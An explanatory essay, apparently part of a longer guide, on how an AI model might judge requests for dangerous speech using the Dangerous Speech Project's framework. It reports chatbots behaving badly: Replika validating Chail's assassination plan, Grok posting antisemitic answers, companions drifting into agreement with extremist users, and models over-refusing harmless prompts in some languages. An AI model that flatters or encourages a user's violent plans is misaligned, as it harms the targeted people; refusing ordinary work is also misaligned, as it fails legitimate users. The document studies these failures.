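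The assistant can make the explanation harder to remove by discussing each technique in its own prose and quoting a few words as illustration, without composing a finished leaflet. A student would learn about as much from this version, but an agitator would still have to write most of the leaflet himself. No precaution prevents every distortion. For example, a user could turn an accurate account of one burglary into a claim that all the families are burglars.

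Some second speakers repeat a message unchanged but add their own influence to it. In November 2017 Donald Trump, then US president, retweeted violent videos that Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the far-right group Britain First, had shared. One video's title falsely described an attacker as a Muslim migrant. Fransen had 52,776 followers and Trump had more than 42 million, so his retweets gave the videos a much larger audience, as well as a president's endorsement.

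Some people spread a message by translating it, and AI can do that work for them. The Middle East Institute describes an Islamic State supporter who used AI to turn a spoken Arabic propaganda message into Arabic, Indonesian and English text. The example comes from a November 2023 report by Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, which found relatively little evidence at the time that extremists were systematically exploiting generative AI. This would be a transformation request, meaning a request to translate, summarize, classify or edit text that the user supplies. The assistant adds no new argument by translating such a message, but it can still add risk by making the argument available to people who couldn't have understood it before. The translation is useful for the same reason to an analyst who needs to know what the group is telling its followers.

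### When users say who they are

Users often explain themselves by saying that they teach history, moderate a forum or belong to the group the text is about. The first two claims are about why the user wants the text. Group membership can also change what the words mean, because people sometimes reclaim a slur by using it for themselves.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether language models could take account of a speaker's membership in the group a slur names. They turned posts from Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and filled each with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when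 the author was a member and 82.4% when the author was an outsider.

The models did badly on the posts by members, mostly because they raised false alarms. Without information about the author, the best of three general language models had an F1 score of 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Adding a sentence saying the author was a member raised the best score only to 0.39. Adding four worked examples as well raised LLaMA 2's score to 0.53 and GPT-3.5's to 0.47, but made Mistral's slightly worse.

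The added sentence helped more with posts by outsiders, where GPT-3.5, for example, improved from 0.72 to 0.81. Even where the wording made the author's membership obvious (one template includes "some of us"), no model scored above 0.24. Harmful posts were rare in that set, which lowers the score, but the models still flagged many harmless ones.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current assistants treat such claims. The study also concerned harmful uses of slurs, a broader subject than the risk of violence. The annotators' judgments are the more durable finding. These annotators, who came from the targeted groups, thought the author's identity changed whether most of the posts were harmful, so a system that ignores identity will get many of them wrong.

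The researchers could stipulate who the author was, but an assistant has only the user's word, and anyone can claim to be a teacher. An assistant that believes every such claim will write propaganda for people who have learned what to say. Ignoring all of them would mean treating teachers and moderators as suspects and telling gay users that they can't describe themselves in their own words. It would also discard evidence, since most people who say they are teachers presumably are, especially when the rest of the request looks like a lesson.

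An assistant can reasonably judge a user's claim about her role by considering what would happen if it were false. Suppose a user says that she is a moderator and asks what a coded insult in a post means. If she is lying, the assistant has only explained an insult, so it can take her word. Suppose instead that she asks for fifty new posts calling the barracks families vermin, in order to test her forum's filter. If she is lying, the assistant has supplied a propaganda campaign, so her claim needs more support than her word. Instructions from an operator that runs a moderation service would provide some support, though an operator can lie too.

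A user's membership in the targeted group counts for less than it seems to when the text is meant for other people. A man from the barracks might want a bitter parody of what the town says about his family, and he may be sincere. But he gives his explanation only in the chat. If the parody circulates without his name, readers will see only the accusations, and their effect will no longer depend on who asked for them.

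### The company and the law

The company is easiest to recognize as a speaker when its product posts in public. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave antisemitic answers to users on the social network X. Readers could see that the answers came from Grok, and the company took responsibility for them. X later posted that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Good Morning America, 2025).

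A leaflet drafted in private doesn't carry the company's name, so the name can't make readers take it more seriously. The company still has influence because it decides what its model will argue for every user. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give suppliers of persuasive AI considerable leverage even if everybody had equal access to it. A model that wrote harsh leaflets about one group but refused to write them about another could push many local quarrels in the same direction. The assistant may be able to identify the company that built it, but it can't determine from one conversation how many other people are asking for the same leaflet.

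Legal writers have tried to divide responsibility between the company and the user. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines the question under US law, partly through defamation, which concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation. In defamation law, a person "publishes" a statement by communicating it to anyone other than its subject. An assistant's private reply can therefore count as publication to the user, and the user publishes it again if he forwards it.

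They imagine several requests about a man called Brian Lee. If someone asks what crimes Lee has committed and the AI invents a robbery, it has made a false factual claim. They argue that if a user instead asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee and then passes it off as true, the user may be liable but the company should not be. This user is a second speaker in the Project's sense.

They find a third request ambiguous. In it, someone asks for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery. The AI may invent material for what looks like a story, while the user takes it as evidence. The man with the leaflet would be making much the same request if he asked for facts proving that the barracks families are dangerous.

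The more the user does to get the harmful text, the more responsibility shifts to them. A court might treat someone who used elaborate prompts to get past a model's safeguards as a "superseding cause", whose own act breaks the link between the developer and the harm. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) applies this to a hypothetical in which Islamic State uses ChatGPT to recruit attackers. The developer could argue that the group had repurposed the system, and it would be difficult to prove that the developer knew about that particular use. Someone suing for negligence would have more room to argue that the developer should have taken better precautions.

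Henderson and colleagues point out that sometimes nobody may be liable. Courts usually require that a speaker had a certain state of mind, such as knowing that a statement was false. Software has no state of mind, the company rarely knows about any one reply, and the user may have believed what he read.

They also doubt that Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post, covers new text that a model writes. Its protection may weaken further as a company does more to shape its model's answers, because the answers then look more like the company's own speech. This could discourage companies from making their models safer, although a company that does this work can also cite it as evidence of reasonable care.

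This analysis dates from 2023 and covers one country, and later rulings may have changed the law. Defamation is also an imperfect guide to dangerous speech, which usually targets a group and may be accurate. More importantly, courts decide who was to blame after somebody has been hurt, while an assistant has to judge the risk before anyone has read the leaflet. Even if a court later held the man wholly responsible, that would do little to protect the families in the barracks, so his liability is not a good reason for the assistant to write the leaflet.

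## Audience: the user and the readers who may follow

The Dangerous Speech Project holds that dangerous speech is unlikely to lead to violence without a susceptible audience. If everyone near the old barracks already liked the newcomers, even a vicious leaflet about them would have little effect. An assistant has to consider both the man who asked for the leaflet, who will certainly read it, and his neighbours, who may never see it.

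### What makes people susceptible

Fear is the most obvious cause of an audience's susceptibility to dangerous speech. People may be afraid because they have lived through violence, expect it soon, or hear frightening messages all day. The Dangerous Speech Project also lists economic hardship, alienation, unresolved collective trauma and social norms that favour obedience to authority. People who have trouble telling truth from lies are also easier to frighten. The Project cites 2018 research suggesting that people with less experience of digital media are more easily fooled by false images.

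Speakers can also make an audience more susceptible with language that is harmless by itself. The Project's example is "kinship talk", telling members of a group that they are one family or even share the same blood. A leaflet might open by saying that everyone on these streets is family and looks after their own. That sentence contains no hallmark, but it could make an accusation in the next paragraph more effective.

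Even a terrible situation doesn't make everyone in it susceptible to dangerous speech. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes how Rwanda's Muslim community, which had both Hutu and Tutsi members, refused to take part in the 1994 genocide. Its members hid people in their homes and mosques, and some died fighting back. Religious leaders played a key part in organizing this resistance. Someone who knew only that a reader was a Hutu in Rwanda in 1994 would have guessed wrongly about the Hutus in this community, and an assistant often knows even less about a leaflet's readers.

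### The most susceptible reader

The Project tells analysts to predict a message's effect on the people most susceptible or most likely to commit violence, not on the average reader. This is sensible because three people can set fire to a house after reading a leaflet that a hundred others ignored. The Project adds that a few members of a group are usually susceptible even when the group as a whole doesn't seem to be.

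If an assistant applied this instruction literally to unknown readers, almost any inflammatory text would count as dangerous. The assistant can't rule out that a violent man will read the leaflet, but it can't rule that out for a chapter of a novel or an essay on Nazi propaganda either. Since there is always a susceptible reader somewhere, the audience test would give the same answer every time, and the assistant would be judging texts by their content alone, which the five-factor method was supposed to avoid.

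The definition of dangerous speech sets one limit on which readers to consider, because it concerns a message's own audience. The relevant person is the most susceptible likely reader, not the most susceptible person in the world. The likely readers of the leaflet are the households near the barracks, while those of a handout on propaganda may be a class of seventeen-year-olds with a teacher in the room.

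Dangerousness is also a matter of degree. A text ranks low on the Project's spectrum if only one reader among thousands is receptive, and much higher if it reaches a street where many people already expect to be attacked. Most readers who come to hate a group still don't attack it. Moral, cultural, political and legal inhibitions can all stop hateful views from turning into violence (Bahador, 2021, *Countering hate speech online*).

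Bahador distinguishes violent extremists from "the vulnerable", who resemble the members of a hate group and might come to support it. A man who has already decided to attack the barracks doesn't need a leaflet to persuade him, although it might help him find others to join him. The leaflet could have the most effect on a frightened neighbour who hasn't decided anything. An assistant that considers only the most violent reader imaginable may therefore misjudge how much risk the leaflet adds.

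The assistant still doesn't know who will read the leaflet, but it can now consider how susceptible the likely readers are, and the user's description sometimes helps. If he says that his neighbors have been meeting to discuss how to defend themselves, the assistant has a reason to be more careful.

### Two audiences for one reply

People who ask for a speech are often not its audience. A candidate already believes what she wants to tell the voters, a debating student has to argue whichever side she drew, and a novelist may despise the character who is speaking. The "you" in the leaflet refers to the neighbours. The man who asked for it presumably believes most of it already, though seeing his suspicions in confident prose, with reasons he hadn't thought of, might make him more certain.

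The assistant's reply can also include remarks outside the leaflet. Suppose it writes a restrained draft asking the council to hold a public meeting, then adds, "You're right to be afraid of these families." The neighbours will never see that sentence, but it may be the most dangerous part of the reply, because it tells a frightened man that his fear is justified. By contrast, a villain's speech written for a novelist may leave her unmoved but still influence other readers.

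The assistant therefore has to judge the draft by its effect on later readers and everything else by its effect on the user.

### When the audience is one person

Dangerous speech doesn't need a crowd. The Project suggests that a lone attacker can be understood either as the most susceptible member of a group or as an audience of one. Its example is Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, who read *The Turner Diaries*. The Project counts the novel as dangerous speech even though McVeigh didn't attack one of the racial or religious groups it vilifies.

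The novel's author had no way of knowing what McVeigh was planning. A chatbot may have much more warning, because its reader can tell it what he intends to do before it writes its next reply. The clearest documented example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Chail was 19 and had spent three weeks talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the Replika app. He told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. According to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*, it replied, "That's very wise." When he asked whether he would be able to do it, it replied, "Yes, you will."

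The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Hilliard (2023) found that Chail had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow in November and didn't join Replika until 2 December. Many people still know the case as the story of a chatbot that talked a man into treason, and *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) opens with the encouragement.

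The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One psychiatrist thought his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and the prosecution's psychiatrist thought its support might have reinforced his intentions. Three days before the break-in, Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

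But on 11 December the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and Hilliard accepted his account. The chatbot thus seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to end it. That is about what one would expect from a system that mostly agreed with whatever Chail had just written but objected when he talked about dying.

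Chail planned to kill one person, so his case would normally fall outside the definition of dangerous speech. One could argue that the Queen represented a group to him, since he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre and had ideas about destroying old empires. But the quoted replies don't accuse any group of anything and contain none of the five hallmarks. "That's very wise" would be harmless in almost any other conversation, so an assistant can't judge a reply like this without considering what the user has just said he will do.

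### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, called Chail's case the only confirmed one in which a chatbot helped someone radicalize himself towards political violence, though he mentioned a French prosecution that might prove similar. In the other cases he lists from 2025, people mostly used AI to plan attacks, for example by asking about explosives.

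Few of these attacks clearly fit the definition. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT to research explosives and how to evade the police. He doesn't appear to have targeted a group. The bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, attacked a group only if the clinic's patients and staff count as one. The attempted stabbing of Israeli police officers comes closer to fitting, because the Dangerous Speech Project accepts that a profession can define a group.

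The best fit is a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three female classmates. The attack resembled other misogynist violence, so the attacker was probably targeting girls as a group. But the report doesn't establish that the chatbot made the attacker hate girls.

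A mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the 18-year-old attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and that OpenAI didn't contact the local police even though its safety team had recommended doing so. The family of a critically wounded child has sued the company. Neither account of the shooting identifies a group as the target.

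These cases are weak evidence that chatbots turn people against groups, but better evidence that some people planning violence will tell a chatbot about it, which creates a chance to detect the plan.

### Can a conversation change what someone believes?

Talking to an AI can weaken a false belief. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024, 2,190 people each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory using facts that addressed their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

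The result was surprising because researchers had often found such beliefs hard to shift. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum warns that corrections often fail, and may even strengthen a belief, when they threaten someone's sense of identity. Believing a conspiracy theory also isn't the same as accepting violence, and a man who wants help with a leaflet hasn't asked anyone to change his mind. Still, the experiment gives an assistant good reason to answer a false claim about the barracks with specific evidence instead of assuming that nothing will help.

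The opposite worry is that assistants will agree with people who hold extreme views. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organization that studies extremism. Two analysts separately talked to ten chatbots while posing as users curious about an extremist idea, convinced of it, or ready to act on it. The conversations were about Jews, women and migrants, so the target was always a group. The analysts collected about 1,800 replies and scored each from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk, such as encouraging violence).

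| Chatbot | Type | Average risk score | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
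| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Without Arya, about one reply in thirty scored 4 or 5. A milder failure, which the researchers called "uncritical validation", was much more common. In these replies, the chatbot accepted the user's framing without challenging it. They made up 48.9% of Nomi's replies, 42.5% of Replika's and 23.9% of Gemini's, but no more than 7.2% of the replies from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok.

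Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the chatbots didn't push back harder against pretend users who were closer to acting. Excluding Arya, the average risk score was 1.8 for curious users, 1.6 for convinced ones and 1.7 for those ready to act. The average score also rose during conversations, from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's average rose by 1.5 points, while Claude's didn't rise. In some conversations, Nomi began by rejecting extremist claims and ended by adopting them.

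Some of these differences may come from the method. The researchers set up the companions to be "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal", which probably made them more agreeable. The analysts also pressed harder when a chatbot started to agree with them, so part of the rise in risk may be due to their persistence. A reply could score 4 by supporting hostility but not violence. The general-purpose models also have newer versions now.

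The bigger limitation is that the users were pretending. The study measured what chatbots wrote, not what anybody came to believe, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects conversations about extremism to what people do afterwards. Their findings show that a frightened or hateful user could easily find a chatbot that agrees with him, but not how much difference the agreement would make.

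ChatGPT expressed sympathy for the user's feelings in 43.3% of its replies, more than almost any other chatbot, yet none of its replies scored 4 or 5. An assistant can evidently sympathize with someone's fear without agreeing about its cause. It could tell the man with the leaflet that it must be unsettling to have so many strangers move in while the council explains nothing, but not add that the strangers are planning something.

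### Signs of susceptibility in a conversation

An assistant can look for signs that a user is susceptible, but every sign has an innocent explanation.

Fear of an attack deserves attention because, in the Project's view, almost anyone can commit violence under certain circumstances, especially when they see an imminent threat to themselves or others. But the fear may be accurate. A user who writes that men are coming for his family tonight could be the man with the leaflet, or someone living in the barracks who has heard about the march. Either way, the assistant should help him get to safety and contact the police, and shouldn't encourage him to strike first.

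Grievance is a much weaker sign, because nearly everyone who complains about a landlord, the council or migrants is only complaining. A grievance means more when the user blames every member of a group and dismisses every peaceful remedy as pointless. Loneliness is an even weaker sign than grievance, because many people are lonely and hardly any of them hurt anyone.

Endorsing violence is more direct, but people exaggerate, quote others and write fiction. "Somebody should burn that place down" may be just a figure of speech. The assistant can ask what the user means, which a monitor reading an anonymous post usually can't do.

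Practical details are the strongest sign, especially a target, a date and a weapon. Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and that he was trying out something to hide his scent. At the time, though, his plan could have passed for part of a game, because he also called himself a Sith, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and the chatbot had suggested romantic role play. Even so, encouraging a real assassination would have been a worse mistake than spoiling a game by refusing to encourage an imaginary one.

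These signs can give an assistant a reason to be more careful, but their absence doesn't show that a user is safe. Someone with a violent plan may ask for a leaflet in calm language and mention nothing else.

### Is this profiling?

Many users would dislike an assistant assessing them while it helped with a leaflet. The Project intended its list of conditions for whole audiences, and applying it to individuals would cast suspicion on poor people, lonely people and survivors of violence. Dukić and colleagues observe that young men are overrepresented among both frequent users of AI companions and people vulnerable to conspiratorial beliefs. Even if that is true, it is no reason to distrust a particular young man who asks about immigration.

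The natural reply is that an assistant need only rely on what users say. If a man writes that the barracks should burn, the assistant can detect this without guessing his age, religion or mental health.

This reply is mostly right, but people also say who they are. A user may mention his mosque, his unemployment or a psychiatric diagnosis, and an assistant that became warier for that reason would still be profiling him. It should consider what he says about violence and about the people he is describing. To check itself, the assistant can ask whether it would answer the same words differently if the user had another religion or background. It should also be cautious with its memory of earlier conversations, since an angry remark from six months ago is weak evidence of why somebody wants a leaflet today.

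How serious the objection is depends on what happens after the assistant notices something. A mistake does an innocent user very little harm if the assistant only asks a question or leaves an accusation out of a draft, but it could do him a great deal of harm if company staff read his messages or call the police. Dukić and colleagues want companies to build ways of referring users for help before there is any threat of imminent harm, not just to refuse requests or close accounts.

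Reporting a specific plan to kill people seems justified, but reporting someone who is merely angry and frightened is much harder to justify and could backfire. Chail wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except his chatbot. If people like him expected an assistant to report their moods, some would stop confiding in it, and some might turn to a chatbot like Arya.

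## Social and historical context: judging a place from a prompt

A prompt often contains nothing about what the Dangerous Speech Project calls context, the social and historical conditions in which a message spreads. The man with the leaflet, for example, has never said which town the old barracks are in. If the neighbours there have only grumbled about the newcomers, his leaflet might lead to a bad-tempered public meeting, but if somebody set fire to a migrant hostel in the next street last month, it could help incite another arson attack.

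### What makes a place more dangerous

Past violence between the two groups comes first in the Project's guide. Earlier attacks weaken the psychological barriers that stop most people from taking part in violence, so a message that predicts or encourages another attack is more inflammatory where the groups have already fought. Unresolved grievances have a similar effect, and competition for land or water can matter too. An analyst should also ask whether laws, policies or customs leave one group without protection.

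The guide's example of an unprotected group is the Ahmadi, a religious minority in Pakistan. Pakistani law treats their beliefs as blasphemous, and clerics, politicians and journalists denounce them as traitors to Islam. In October 2017 a court sentenced three Ahmadi men to death for taking down an anti-Ahmadi sign. A fourth man would have faced the same penalty, but in 2014 a teenager walked into the police station where he was being held and shot him dead.

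Suppose somebody asks an assistant for a leaflet calling the Ahmadi traitors to Islam. In Toronto, most readers would see one side of a religious quarrel, and anyone who attacked an Ahmadi could expect the police to come after him. In Pakistan, the leaflet would repeat what readers had already heard from officials, and they would have reason to think the state wouldn't protect the Ahmadi. The Project's preferred remedy, which is for people to answer dangerous speech, would also be harder to use in Pakistan, where men have faced execution for removing a sign.

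This argument rests on circumstances, because nobody can hand out the same leaflet in two countries and compare the number of attacks that follow. It is still persuasive, since each of these differences would plausibly matter by itself.

### The assistant's substitutes for local knowledge

The Project expects its analysts to know a place well. An assistant has learned something about most countries, but it must work out which one is relevant before it can use that knowledge.

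The language of the request is an obvious but weak clue to the user's location, especially if it is English. Even a request in Punjabi could come from Lahore or Leeds. If the assistant guesses Lahore and the user is in Leeds, it is wrong about the user but may still be right about the readers, since people who live abroad write to relatives at home.

A place name is better evidence if the assistant identifies the right place. India and Pakistan each have a city called Hyderabad. People also ask about places they left years ago, are visiting for a week or know only from a history course. A group's name also leaves the context uncertain, because the same group can be powerful in one country and persecuted in another.

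When the user names no place, software is not good at inferring one. In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, Hossain (2025) tested several small open models, and the best correctly identified only 63 of 265 locations. Newer models would presumably do better, but many messages contain no clue to the location. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that only about a quarter of Twitter users gave a location in their public profiles. A product might pass on the rough position of the user's phone, but if the user is travelling, that could be an airport rather than the relevant place.

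The date matters because an election, an anniversary or a funeral can change the mood of a town within days. But the assistant can't infer recent local events from the date alone. A district described as peaceful throughout the model's training data may have had its first lynching last week. The model can also treat a war as ongoing after it has ended.

Web search can correct some of these mistakes. But reporters reach some places late or never, and a search in English may miss what a local radio station reported in another language. So a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a place is calm. A search may also return the rumour itself, reported as news.

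Stored memory has a simpler problem because people's lives change. An assistant may have stored that a user lives in Nairobi when he has since moved away or is writing on behalf of a brother in another county.

### One rumour in two places

Suppose a woman asks for a short message to a parents' WhatsApp group. She wants it to warn that outsiders are abducting children in the area, tell everyone to watch for them, and ask people to pass it on. She doesn't say where she lives.

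A rumour about child kidnappers might lead parents in a quiet town to walk their children to school for a week, and someone might be rude to a door-to-door salesman. In a district where mobs have killed two strangers this month over the same rumour, readers already know that "watch for them" can mean attacking strangers, and some may have taken part in the killings. Mob killings in India have followed rumours of this kind.

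The woman may be sincerely afraid in either place, so her sincerity doesn't help the assistant tell the two apart. *Together We Talk*, a United Nations toolkit made in Sudan (de Reynal, de Filippo and colleagues, 2023), points out that dangerous speech can raise the risk of violence whatever the person sharing it intends.

If the prompts are identical and the assistant has no other information, it can't answer differently for the quiet town and the violent district. Refusing would fail a mother in either place whose neighbour's child really is missing, but writing exactly what she asked for could get a stranger killed.

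A better message would contain only what she knows: which child is missing, where the child was last seen, what the child was wearing and how to reach the police. It would ask parents to collect their children themselves and not to stop or confront strangers. If no child is missing, the assistant can tell her that the only thing to warn people about so far is the rumour. Parents in the quiet town would lose almost nothing from these changes.

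This message isn't completely safe in the other district, where people are already hunting strangers and news of a missing child may be enough to set off an attack. So it is worth asking her which town she means and then searching for recent attacks there.

### How well do models judge speech from different places?

An assistant that knows where the user is must still understand how people there talk. Researchers have mostly tested this on hate speech, which is not the same as a risk of violence. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built short test sentences in four Southeast Asian languages and kept those on which all their native-speaking judges agreed. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label Twitter posts in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026)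 trained a small open model separately on each of 14 languages. All three teams reported F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Model | Best language | Worst language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | OpenAI's o3 | Indonesian, 0.89 | Thai, 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Ng and colleagues | DeepSeek | Vietnamese, 0.77 | Tagalog, 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Muhammad and colleagues | GPT-4o, without examples | Yorùbá, 0.75 | Tigrinya, 0.46 | 0.29 |
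| Bokaei and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained on each language | English, 0.96 | Korean and Chinese, 0.75 | 0.21 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the teams used different material and labels. Posts in some languages may also have been harder to classify. For example, the people who labelled the Tigrinya posts agreed with each other less often than those who labelled the Yorùbá posts. But a much smaller model that Muhammad's team trained on the Tigrinya posts scored 0.76, so difficult posts can't explain most of GPT-4o's poor result. Giving GPT-4o twenty worked examples raised its score to 0.60. GPT-4o did worst in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, the Ethiopian region where a civil war began in 2020.

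GPT-4o and o3 are no longer current, and newer models may have smaller gaps, but the kinds of mistakes are probably slower to change. In Ng's tests, models had particular trouble with local slang and with sentences that quoted hatred to condemn it.

Adding training data from other languages doesn't always help. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages, its score on Persian fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Training on a smaller cluster of languages that included Arabic and Indonesian raised it to 0.83. They hypothesize that shared cultural cues may explain part of this.

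Test sets also contain far more hatred than ordinary conversation does. Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 posts from a single day of Twitter in September 2022, and native speakers judged 0.29% of them hateful. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful posts only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. Detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so plenty of training data isn't enough to make detection reliable.

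Language affects whether an assistant answers. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, an old Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts. Separate safety filters are not a reliable fix. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that in African languages these filters did worse than general-purpose models, sometimes blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones.

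Part of the difference between languages may come from how researchers measure it. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the scoring model missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the reply. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no seems rude.

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) came closer to the question of context by testing nine model configurations in conversations about real conflicts. Some of the prompts contained local slurs, such as "inyenzi" for Tutsi and "kalar" for the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. The best models failed none of these conversations, while Grok 4 failed 60%. In one, an aid worker preparing a report on health needs complained that "kalar communities" were now claiming to be Rohingya. Grok 4 did not object to the slur and repeated the Myanmar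 government's view that the name Rohingya was in dispute.

The average results were worst for Israel-Palestine and Russia-Ukraine and among the best for Rwanda and its neighbours, although training data presumably contains more about the first two conflicts. Kryshtal suggests, but did not test, that models learn about older conflicts from scholars and court judgments, and about current ones from competing partisan accounts. If this is right, an assistant will be least reliable about a conflict while it is still going on.

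This evidence is useful but limited. The 60% figure is about nine out of fifteen conversations. Every conversation was in English, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. "Inyenzi" is also one of the most famous slurs in the study of genocide, so a model that recognizes it may still miss a word that came into use recently and only in one area.

### Lists of local words

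Around the time of the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, some Kalenjin speakers called Kikuyu people "madoadoa", meaning spots that had to be removed, and radio broadcasts urged the Kalenjin to "clear the weeds". Both would look harmless in a request about laundry or gardening. The Project's guide says that speech is often coded like this in the months or years before violence, and becomes plainer just before it starts. An assistant that can't understand coded language will therefore notice the danger late.

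Local people can write down what such words mean. Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for more keywords to use in collecting posts, and social media influencers then asked their followers. The researchers also used lexicons from PeaceTech Lab, a peacebuilding organization, and Hatebase, an online database of hateful terms. They ended up with 88 keywords for hateful posts in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and 24 in Swahili, spoken in Kenya and several of its neighbours.

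The keyword lists also matched many harmless posts. In a first sample of Hausa posts, most were neutral, partly because the keywords meant different things in different regions. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The researchers also report that platforms have censored people in parts of the Global South by searching for keywords without regard to context.

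An assistant could use a lexicon that gives each word's meaning, its target and the region where people use it as an insult. Unlike a filter, it could respond to a listed word by looking at the rest of the request instead of refusing. Somebody would have to keep the entries up to date, since speakers can drop a code word once outsiders learn it. In Sudan, de Reynal and colleagues instead trained people to recognize dangerous speech and to think before sharing it. Such training may stay useful longer than a list because it doesn't depend on particular words.

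### What to assume when the place is unknown

The assistant often won't know the place even after considering every clue, so it has to assume something. The case for assuming the worst is that a lynching can't be undone, while a parent in a quiet town loses very little if her message is more careful than it needed to be. The possible victims also aren't in the conversation, so they can't correct a wrong guess.

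Taken literally, however, this default would treat every user as if he lived where mob violence was likely. Most groups are in danger somewhere, so a harsh sermon about heresy would become suspect in Oslo because of conditions in Pakistan. The default would also restrict people in the dangerous places. An Ahmadi who wants to describe his community's persecution has to repeat the accusations against it, and a reporter in the district with the lynchings has to state the rumour to debunk it.

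An assistant that assumes its user lives somewhere calm would be right far more often than one that assumes danger, because most people who ask for help with an angry text don't live where a massacre is likely. It would also avoid telling users in Kenya or Pakistan that it presumes their neighbours are violent. But its errors would fall every time on the same few districts, where people most need it to be careful, and in some of those districts people speak languages that models handle badly.

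The assistant's default assumption about the place should probably depend on the text. For most requests, including harsh ones about politics or religion, it can assume an ordinary place. It should assume a tense one when the user asks for a ready-to-forward text claiming that an identifiable group is about to attack readers or is taking their children. Such requests are rare, and a version that doesn't accuse the whole group will usually serve an honest user in a calm town just as well. Even then, the assistant should consider only places that fit the clues, and assume the most dangerous of those.

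Neither assumption helps when the assistant doesn't recognize a code word. It would treat "clear the weeds" as gardening advice wherever it assumed the user was.

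## Medium: from a private reply to wider distribution

The Dangerous Speech Project introduces the medium by noting that people talking around a dinner table have a smaller audience than a popular public page on Facebook. A private chat with an assistant has an even smaller audience, because only one person reads it. But while dinner guests go home with a rough memory of what somebody said, the man with the leaflet gets a finished page about the families in the old barracks, which he can print or paste into a Facebook post within a minute.

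The medium covers the form of a message and how it spreads. The Dangerous Speech Project asks how many people the message reaches, whether they encounter it repeatedly, whether they trust the source, whether they have other sources, and which language the speaker uses. For a private reply, each question has one answer for the chat and another for wherever the text goes next, but the assistant usually sees only the chat.

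### Reach

A private output starts with one reader, who can easily copy it to others. The same is true of anything a person types himself, so easy copying doesn't make an assistant's text more dangerous than an ordinary email. The bigger change is that the user can get new versions with very little effort. If the man asks for ten posts instead of one, he can have a worried grandmother, a shopkeeper and a young father each complain about the barracks in their own words. His neighbours might well conclude that many people had noticed the same problem. Writing the ten posts by hand would take him an evening, and they would probably all sound like him.

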